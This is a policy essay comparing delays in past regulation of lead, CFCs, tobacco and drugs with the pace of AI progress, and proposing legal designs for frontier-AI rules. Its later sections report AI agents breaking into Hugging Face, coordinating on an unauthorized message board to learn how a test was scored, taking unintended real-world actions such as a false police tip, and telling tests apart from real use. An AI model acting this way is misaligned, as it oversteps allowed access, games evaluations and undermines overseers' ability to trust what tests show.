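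Congress did not give the FDA power over tobacco until June 2009, nine years after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had none. Philip Morris supported the law, while its main rivals opposed it. Competitors expected the law's advertising restrictions to protect the market share of Philip Morris's Marlboro, the leading brand.

The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to about 20 percent in 2009. Among adults, it fell from 24 percent in 1998 to 21 percent in 2009 and about 12 percent in 2022. Adult smoking had been declining since the 1960s, and taxes, smoking bans and later e-cigarettes also contributed. The drop among teenagers is better evidence that the tobacco settlement mattered, because teenage smoking had been rising for most of the 1990s and young people are sensitive to price.

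### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. In September 1960 a US company applied to sell it in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the German company withdrew it. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the US company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

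Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices. Other senators had just weakened his bill when the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a stronger version less than three months later.

The new law moved the burden of proof to the seller. Companies already had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but now they also had to prove that it worked. They couldn't sell it until the FDA approved it, so a drug stayed off the market if the agency did nothing. The requirement to prove that a drug worked would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The bill already existed for other reasons, and the disaster led Congress to pass it.

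The law passed quickly, but some of its results took years. The FDA also had to review drugs it had cleared since 1938, and in 1972 a court set a timetable because the work was so slow. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, though that figure doesn't measure how many injuries the law prevented. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had also more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients.

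### Testing the possible causes

| Possible cause | Leaded gasoline | CFCs | Tobacco | 1962 drug law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available substitutes | Yes | For sprays, but not yet for refrigerators | Only weak ones, such as nicotine gum | Yes, other sedatives |
| Divided industry | Yes: GM, then large refiners | Yes: DuPont | Yes: Liggett, then Philip Morris | No clear split |
| Focusing event | None near the turning point | Ozone hole | Document leak, but no disaster | Birth defects |
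| Independent measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by doctors abroad |
| Disclosed documents | No | No | Yes | No |
| State or foreign rules | Chicago's 1984 ban, before the last cuts | State and federal limits on sprays | Many local smoking rules | Withdrawals abroad, but no model law |
| Deadline or default | EPA set its own dates | Court timetable for the EPA | Not before the settlement | No, but the law reversed a default |

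Effective regulation seems to depend less on whether a substitute exists than on whether a powerful company expects to profit from it, or at least not to lose much. Substitutes for leaded gasoline existed in the 1920s, and substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s, but companies had little reason to sell them. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs came before the most important substitutes were ready.

Regulation can be slow even when an industry is divided. After Britain passed a factory law for textiles in 1833, Josiah Wedgwood, of the English pottery family, asked the government to extend it to potteries, partly so that less careful competitors would face the same costs. Other manufacturers objected, and Needleman and Gee write that legal controls on lead took about 30 years. A single company that wants a rule may therefore achieve little, though DuPont and the large refiners had much more influence in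 their industries than Wedgwood had in his.

The refinery deaths of 1924 were as shocking as many events that led to laws. They led to local bans and a national inquiry, but the companies argued that the danger was confined to factories, and Congress had no strong bill ready to pass, as it did when the thalidomide disaster became public in 1962. A disaster isn't always necessary, though, since the spray can rules of the 1970s came without one.

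Independent scientists had measured the harm in all four cases. But good studies linked smoking to cancer more than 40 years before the tobacco settlement, and Patterson published his results 21 years before the EPA's strictest limit on leaded gasoline. Measuring the harm probably makes an effective rule possible but has little effect on when it comes.

Disclosed documents were important for regulation only in the tobacco industry. In the 1970s, lawyers for injured workers found letters in which asbestos executives discussed keeping the dangers quiet. The letters helped win lawsuits but didn't lead to a lasting federal ban.

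Rules adopted in one place can also fail to spread to others. Many European countries banned or restricted lead paint between 1909 and the 1930s, while the United States allowed it in homes until the 1970s. The city and state bans on leaded gasoline in the 1920s didn't last, and people had forgotten them by 1984, when the *New York Times* called Chicago's ban the first of its kind.

### Whether agencies obey commands and deadlines

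Historical cases provide little evidence about how to write a law so that an agency will act on it, but better statistical evidence exists. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee) collected 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Department of the Interior power to write rules, and checked whether the department had issued at least one final rule under each.

| Wording of the law | Laws | Laws that led to a rule |
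| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory, such as "shall issue" | 72 | 63% |
| Permissive, such as "may issue" | 318 | 36% |
| All | 390 | 41% |

The difference remained after they accounted for the law's importance, the department's workload and other factors. In their simplest model, mandatory wording raised the chance of a rule from about 38 to 56 percent. Mandatory wording also seems to speed up rulemaking. According to The Regulatory Review, a later analysis found that the median wait for a rule was just over a year when Congress ordered one and many years when Congress left the choice to the agency.

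However, the department ignored more than a third of Congress's direct orders, some for 20 years or longer. Yackee and Yackee doubt that it simply lacked staff, because it kept issuing optional rules in the meantime. It may have disliked what Congress had asked for, or a later Congress may have lost interest. The study covers only one department and counts a weak rule the same as a strong one.

The evidence for deadlines is weaker. Only 27 of the 390 laws had one. In one of the models, a deadline raised the chance of a rule from 39 to 60 percent, but the result met only a loose statistical standard, and in the simplest model it failed to meet even that. Agencies across the federal government missed 52 percent of the dated deadlines that Congress set over about 20 years (1,400 of 2,684), according to the R Street Institute's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report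 says*. In an extreme example from Sylvester (2024), federal agencies were due to begin enforcing a law on identity cards in May 2025, 17 years after its first compliance deadline.

A missed deadline can still speed up a rule. If an agency given two years takes five, but would have taken eight without a deadline, it has still finished three years sooner. The R Street Institute (2018) cites research suggesting that deadlines may increase delay, but this is partly because agencies with deadlines set overoptimistic target dates and miss them. Rules with and without deadlines are also hard to compare. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that Congress tends to put deadlines on more important rules and on only a few agencies, so those rules might have been slow or fast even without deadlines.

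Deadlines also help outsiders sue an agency that fails to act. Without a deadline, a court will usually order the agency to act only if its delay is unreasonable, which is a vague test. A missed deadline is obvious, but even a successful lawsuit takes time, and companies remain unregulated in the meantime.

### Laws with a default

Congress can instead decide what will happen if an agency does nothing. By 1984, after a scandal had driven out much of the EPA's leadership, Congress no longer trusted the agency to control hazardous waste. It passed a law that year ordering the EPA to set standards for treating hazardous waste before companies put it in the ground. The law divided the wastes into groups, each with its own deadline. For some groups, a default that lawyers call a "hammer" banned companies from burying the waste at all if the EPA missed the deadline.

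The hammer reverses the usual incentive. Suppose a company would have to spend $10 million a year to treat its waste, while a complete ban on burying it would cost the company $50 million a year. Under an ordinary law, the company saves $10 million for each year it delays the standards. Under the 1984 law, each year of delay past the deadline costs it an extra $40 million, so it has a strong reason to help the EPA finish the standards on time.

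The EPA met the first deadline, in November 1986, and the last, in May 1990, both of which carried the threat of a ban. For some groups of waste with deadlines in between, the law had a milder default that let companies keep burying the waste under certain conditions. The EPA left many of those wastes until the final round. This suggests that the strength of the default matters, although the EPA may also have saved the hardest wastes for last.

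Hurrying had drawbacks. An appeals court threw out parts of the 1990 standards two years later, and the EPA had to give companies extra time where there weren't enough treatment plants. A default can also be too harsh to be credible. If it would close an industry that millions depend on, companies can expect legislators to postpone it, as they have postponed other laws shortly before they took effect.

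The 1990 law on nutrition labels had a milder default, under which the FDA's proposed rules would become final if the agency missed its deadline. The FDA missed the deadline in November 1992 and issued final rules about two months later. Yackee and Yackee found no hammers among their 390 laws, so the evidence for hammers comes from a few cases.

### What four famous cases can't show

Four cases are too few to separate seven possible causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four. The causes also influenced one another. For example, the ban on CFC sprays made CFCs less profitable and so made DuPont more interested in substitutes, which helped divide the industry.

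All four cases also ended in regulation, so they don't show how often the same conditions failed to produce it. Suppose independent scientists had measured the harm in 90 percent of the cases that ended in regulation and 80 percent of those that didn't. Learning that such measurements existed would then raise an estimated 50 percent chance of regulation to only 53 percent.

The two volumes of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which include the chapter by Needleman and Gee, cover many more hazards, and long delays between warning and regulation are common among them. The United States and Europe phased out leaded gasoline 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning. Britain banned asbestos about a century after a factory inspector's report in 1898. The United States banned PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, about 40 years after evidence emerged that they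 harmed workers.

These figures make past governments look slower than they may have seemed at the time. The agency counts from the earliest warning, when a sensible official might still have had doubts, and it mostly chose hazards that turned out to be real. Its 2013 volume does include a review of 88 supposed false alarms, which concluded that only four were in fact false alarms. That is some evidence that regulators seldom act on imaginary dangers, but it doesn't show how many early warnings turned out to be wrong before anyone acted on them.

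### Ranking the predictors

The order below runs from the strongest support to the weakest, and the first four are close.

1. **A divided industry.** Large companies broke with their industry near the turning point for lead and CFCs, and their reasons are well documented. Tobacco fits less neatly, because Liggett was small and Philip Morris changed sides only after the settlement.
2. **Substitutes that established companies can sell or easily adopt.** These are often what divides the industry, so it is hard to give them separate credit. Tobacco companies accepted restrictions without a good substitute.
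3. **Independent measurement.** It was present every time, but sometimes for decades before a rule.
4. **Mandatory wording and strong defaults.** Mandatory wording has the best statistical support of anything on the list, though only from one department. Defaults have a convincing logic and a few successes.
5. **A focusing event.** It can make a law pass within months if a bill is ready. Without one, as in 1924, the attention may fade first.
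6. **State or foreign rules.** Limits on CFC sprays changed the industry's interests, but governments have ignored each other's rules for decades.
7. **Disclosed documents.** They were very important for tobacco and had little effect on the other three.
8. **A deadline with no default.** Agencies miss about half of these, and the evidence that deadlines make them act at all is modest.

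## How long delays compare with the speed of AI progress

A limit on silica dust was still useful 42 years after NIOSH recommended it, because the dust had not changed. AI models change within months, so a rule that arrives a few years late may cover systems that nobody uses any more and come too late to prevent the damage. The harm from a delay therefore depends on how quickly AI is improving, and the available measures of that speed differ.

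### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the same tasks to people and to models, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, then fits a curve that predicts how often a model will succeed at tasks of each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

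A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. It does not mean that the model could replace an office worker for two hours, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. The people who set the times were also new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day of a job.

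METR originally estimated that the longest time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

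METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran an earlier version of METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

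Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

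A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen 7.1 times as fast, by 0.156 a year, since February 2026.

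This may be a one-time recovery. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Progress on broader indexes of ability did not speed up at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use a longer answer to work through a problem. The loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

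Better evidence of a general speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied the company and concluded that its models' abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

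Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have multiplied researchers' work if AI progress has doubled in speed. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the pace of new methods with the same computing power requires nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a multiple of 4 to 9, and perhaps 10 now that easier discoveries are running out. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12.

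Anthropic's faster progress may have a more ordinary explanation, a one-time gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around that time on three of four measures. If Anthropic had the same gain a year later, its progress may stay at the faster rate without accelerating further.

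### Evidence of slower progress

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on November 29. Both statements could be true if other gains have become harder to find and AI's help has made up the difference.

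Data on how company staff use AI also suggest shorter tasks than METR's chart does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of that chart with data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its staff's real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models, the gaps were smaller, at 33 and 41 times. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

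Models still do badly when a task requires judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for Epoch AI's employees. METR asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, though the newest models did noticeably better than models from a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

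The best measure for regulation depends on the danger. A computer can easily check whether a model has broken into a system, so METR's chart, which shows fast progress, is probably a good guide to hacking. It is a worse guide to dangers that would require a model to use sound judgment for months, such as running a company or a political campaign without help.

### What forecasters expect

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a given capability level. Some of the most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the group's spring estimates. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa forecasts slower progress.

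| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the year | *METR Time Horizons* | AI that matches people generally in about three years, as a median |
| February | Kwa | AI does 99 percent of AI research by about 2032 |
| April | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Kokotajlo's median for replacing human programmers at an AI company is mid-2028 |
| November 6 | Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
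| November 10 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that outperforms a company's best human researchers is likely in 2027. There is a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 |

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that timelines have shortened but calls runaway self-improvement "far from inevitable." Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the most extreme version of the view that experiments limit progress. A shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

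These forecasts change quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. Three months later, they shortened their timelines sharply, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by then.

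Forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low.

The November forecasts are also not fully independent, because Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project were all responding to the same partly redacted report. Legislators have good reason to take the early dates seriously, but they should write laws that would still work if all of them are wrong.

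### Past delays measured in doublings

Dividing the length of a delay by the doubling time gives the number of times METR's horizon would double before a rule took effect. The table uses the latest doubling time (3.6 months) and the older one (seven months).

| Delay | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA's quickest significant standard | 15 | 4 | 2 |
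| The EU's postponement of rules for hiring software | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Wait after passage in the SAFE AI Act | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Colorado, from its first AI law to the start of its replacement | 31 | 9 | 4 |
| OSHA's average standard | 93 | 26 | 13 |

Because each doubling builds on the last, small differences in the doubling time soon produce large differences in the horizon. At the faster rate, the horizon would grow about 18-fold over 15 months and 390-fold over 31 months. At the slower rate, it would grow about 4-fold and 22-fold over the same periods.

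The calculation is meaningless for the longest delays. Twenty-six doublings of a 40-hour work week come to more than a million years of work. No person could do such a task, so METR could not measure how long it takes. Even in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Growth may also slow well before then. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. The table is most useful for delays of a year or two. It shows that even OSHA's shortest time would cover several doublings.

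Harm does not necessarily grow in proportion to a model's capability. Some dangers appear only above a certain level of capability, since a model that can do nine of the ten steps in an attack may be no use to someone who can't do the tenth. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Less capable models can also do harm if people give them too much freedom. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

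A rule meant to prevent an irreversible disaster with transformative AI can only work if it takes effect before the danger arises. The next three cases concern such rules, and they treat AI as transformative once it can do nearly all white-collar work. Rules about existing harms, such as fake nude images, protect people from the day they take effect, however quickly AI advances.

### If transformative AI arrives before 2028

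This leaves about 13 months from December 2026, and almost any delaying tactic could last longer than that. A company that stalls a state bill until the 2027 session ends may not face it again until 2028. Cigarette makers printed no picture warnings during the almost four years between their second lawsuit over the warnings and the appeals court ruling that rejected their free-speech argument. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect too late even if Congress passed it in January 2027. An agency would not have time for an ordinary rulemaking, even with a company's full cooperation.

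The rules most likely to matter are California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models, both already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which soon will be. Governments would learn more from these rules about what developers are doing, but they could not use the two state laws to stop a release.

A new federal law would help only if Congress wrote the main duties into the law itself and had them take effect almost immediately. The executive branch can move faster. A White House group told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by December 31 without waiting for a statute, though a company may be freer to ignore an instruction than a law.

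### If it arrives in the early 2030s

If transformative AI arrives in January 2032, close to Kwa's forecast, a single delay would usually end in time. The SAFE AI Act, passed in January 2027, would have been in force for three and a half years. Courts could settle the early lawsuits over state AI laws, and agencies could correct their first mistakes.

Several ordinary delays in a row could still use up the time. If an agency proposed a rule in June 2027 and took OSHA's average of 39 months to finish it, the final rule would appear in September 2030. If a court case then took 27 months, as the one over the 1989 asbestos ban did, it would end in December 2032. If the court suspended the rule during the case, companies would not have to obey it until almost a year after the systems it was meant for had arrived.

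Preemption would be the most dangerous delay tactic because it lasts longest. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have run until 2035. A three-year limit on state laws, like the one in the June 2026 draft, would expire by early 2030 if Congress passed it soon. States would then have about two years to act.

### If it arrives later

If the date is 2040, even an average OSHA rulemaking that began now would finish in September 2034, more than five years earlier. Governments would have time to run trials, let states experiment, and revise a rule two or three times. Waiting for better evidence would also be more useful, as long as somebody was collecting it.

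Only the longest delays would outlast this period. The states that fully repealed their preemption of smoke-free rules took 11 years on average, so a federal preemption law passed in 2027 might last until 2038. The fight over picture warnings on cigarettes has already lasted more than 13 years. By 2038, though, entrenchment would be the greater obstacle, because a government that waited until then to limit AI training might face an economy that had depended on data centers for a decade.

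### The 2026 intrusions by AI agents

The history of other industries suggests that effective rules depend on more than how much time is available. As of December 2026, AI meets some of the conditions that preceded rules on lead, CFCs, tobacco and drugs. The most visible is a possible focusing event, a sudden harm that moves an issue up the political agenda.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests, after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Meta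 and Google confirmed similar intrusions.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a false police tip and 20 visa forms that Claude submitted through a State Department site. In response, Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

These incidents did far less damage than thalidomide, and they may fade from attention as the refinery deaths of 1924 did. But Congress had no strong bill on leaded gasoline ready in 1924, and it now has three on frontier models. The incidents have already influenced at least one of these bills, the SAFE AI Act.

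*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an October AP-NORC poll, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Such polls show that a rule would be popular, but not that voters would punish a legislator for delaying it.

### Lawsuits against developers

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Four days earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to block further work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the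 companies' own warnings about danger.

Either group could make a difference without winning. If the companies fail to get a case dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which might show whether a developer knew its safeguards were weak. Those documents would also be the best evidence of whether any company has delayed rules on purpose. But Mississippi's tobacco lawsuit took four and a half years to produce a national settlement. At that pace, the AI cases would end around the middle of 2031.

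Employees may be a quicker source of evidence of risk. On November 24, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. This is one outlet's account of private opinions, and staff disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. Even so, DuPont changed its position on CFCs soon after its own scientists concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer.

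### Divisions, substitutes and measurement

AI developers are less united than the tobacco companies were in 1954. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response, publishes the company's loss curve and discusses how such limits might work.

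These proposals are voluntary, and no leading AI developer yet expects to profit from binding limits on the whole industry, the way DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs. If each company supports only its own version of a rule, their disagreement can prolong the debate.

It is also unclear what could replace a frontier model. Developers already sell older or weaker models that can do many of the same jobs, but customers pay for a frontier model because of what those models can't do. If the danger comes from a narrow ability, such as designing a weapon, a company could remove that ability and sell the model without it, but if the danger comes from the general ability to act independently, there may be no safer product that is equally useful.

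Independent measurement is growing, and METR's study of Anthropic went further inside an AI company than most outside research. But METR needed Anthropic's permission, and OpenAI chose which 13 models' losses to publish. Patterson could measure lead in the environment without asking Ethyl for access. Unlike lead, a model that recognizes a safety test may also behave better during the test than in use. METR's *Notes* describe work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who found that recent models can increasingly tell tests of their behavior from tests of their ability.

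AI therefore meets the less reliable conditions more clearly than the more reliable ones. There have been alarming incidents, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed rules. But the industry has not split decisively, AI has no obvious substitute, and the available measurements depend on companies' consent.

### Powers granted before an emergency

Congress can save time by settling what authority officials have before they need to use it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done this by allowing emergency halts of up to 45 days at first. An official with that power could act within days of a warning. Without it, the official would have to go to court or look for an older statute that happened to apply.

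A fast decision is more likely to be wrong. Suppose one frontier model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so almost three quarters of the halts would be mistakes. If each halt postponed $3 billion in sales, the 67 halts would postpone about $200 billion. Even if all those sales were lost, the halts would be worthwhile if each dangerous model they stopped would otherwise have done more than about $11 billion in damage. A second test during the 45 days could allow most of the wrongly halted models to be released early.

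An administration could also abuse the power to halt any model. A president might threaten a company during a quarrel like Trump's with Anthropic over military use, or shield a friendly competitor's product from scrutiny. Congress can reduce this risk by making each order expire quickly, requiring written evidence of a defined danger, and giving the company a hearing before a judge within days. It would also need to fund enough testers to produce that evidence. These protections would slow the government slightly, but far less than a rulemaking would.

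### Duties that start at a measured capability

A law can also tie a duty to what a model can do instead of to a date. For example, developers might have to pass an outside security audit before releasing any model that could break into well-defended computer systems without help. The duty would start whenever AI reached that level, so legislators would not have to choose between the forecasts for 2027 and 2032.

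Based on OpenAI's loss figures, a limit set 0.1 below the current loss would have taken about four and a half years to reach at the rate before February 2026, but would take less than eight months at the rate since then. A fixed compliance date would be badly wrong in one of those cases.

The hard part is choosing the measure. OpenAI calculated its losses on its own private code, so another company's figure would not be comparable. A limit based on loss alone would miss dangerous abilities that a model gained later through reinforcement learning. Time horizons measure the whole model, but less precisely. ErnestScribbler's possible 2.3-fold error would move a trigger by about four months at the latest doubling time and about eight months at the older one.

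Thresholds also go out of date. One set at eight times the current horizon would last less than 11 months if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. After that, it would cover every new leading model, including harmless ones. A regulator therefore needs the power to revise thresholds, and the law can require a review every six months. But if each revision needs a full rulemaking, companies can delay it through the usual procedures. Keeping the old threshold in force until the new one is ready would at least remove their incentive to delay.

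Someone also has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI," which roughly means that AI has doubled the pace of improvement. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. A company that had to stop selling at such a threshold would have a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't reached it, so someone outside the company should decide.

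### Defaults and federal floors

An AI law could include a default like the one in the 1984 hazardous waste law, so that developers would gain nothing from delaying a standard. For example, if the government did not publish a testing standard within six months, developers would have to pass an outside audit before releasing a frontier model.

A total ban on new models would probably be too harsh to be credible. A milder default would make each developer's published safety plan legally binding until the agency finished its rules. The companies wrote those plans, so they could hardly argue that they needed years to prepare. They might respond by writing vaguer plans, so the law would need to specify what a plan must contain.

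A federal floor saves time by leaving state rules in force while Congress and the agencies work on national ones. If the national rules take three years, people in California and New York still have some protection. Companies would still have to follow each state's laws, but that costs them little while the laws on frontier models are so similar.

### Competition with China

If an American rule slowed American developers and China did not adopt a similar one, Chinese companies would have time to catch up. This objection is strongest against limits on training. It applies much less to requirements for reporting, security or tests that evaluators can run during training, because these take little of a developer's time.

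An American lab that moves faster may still lose its lead to theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company soon built an AI that outperformed its best researchers, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. They favor an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they are right about theft, a rule requiring better security would protect the American lead even if it delayed a release by a month.

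DuPont took a similar position on CFCs, opposing rules for the United States alone while supporting an international treaty. An AI company that objects to a limit on training only because of China should likewise be willing to support a law that imposes the limit once China adopts a comparable one and inspectors can verify China's compliance. Such a condition would let China block the limit, so it makes no sense for duties that place little burden on American companies, such as reporting dangerous incidents.
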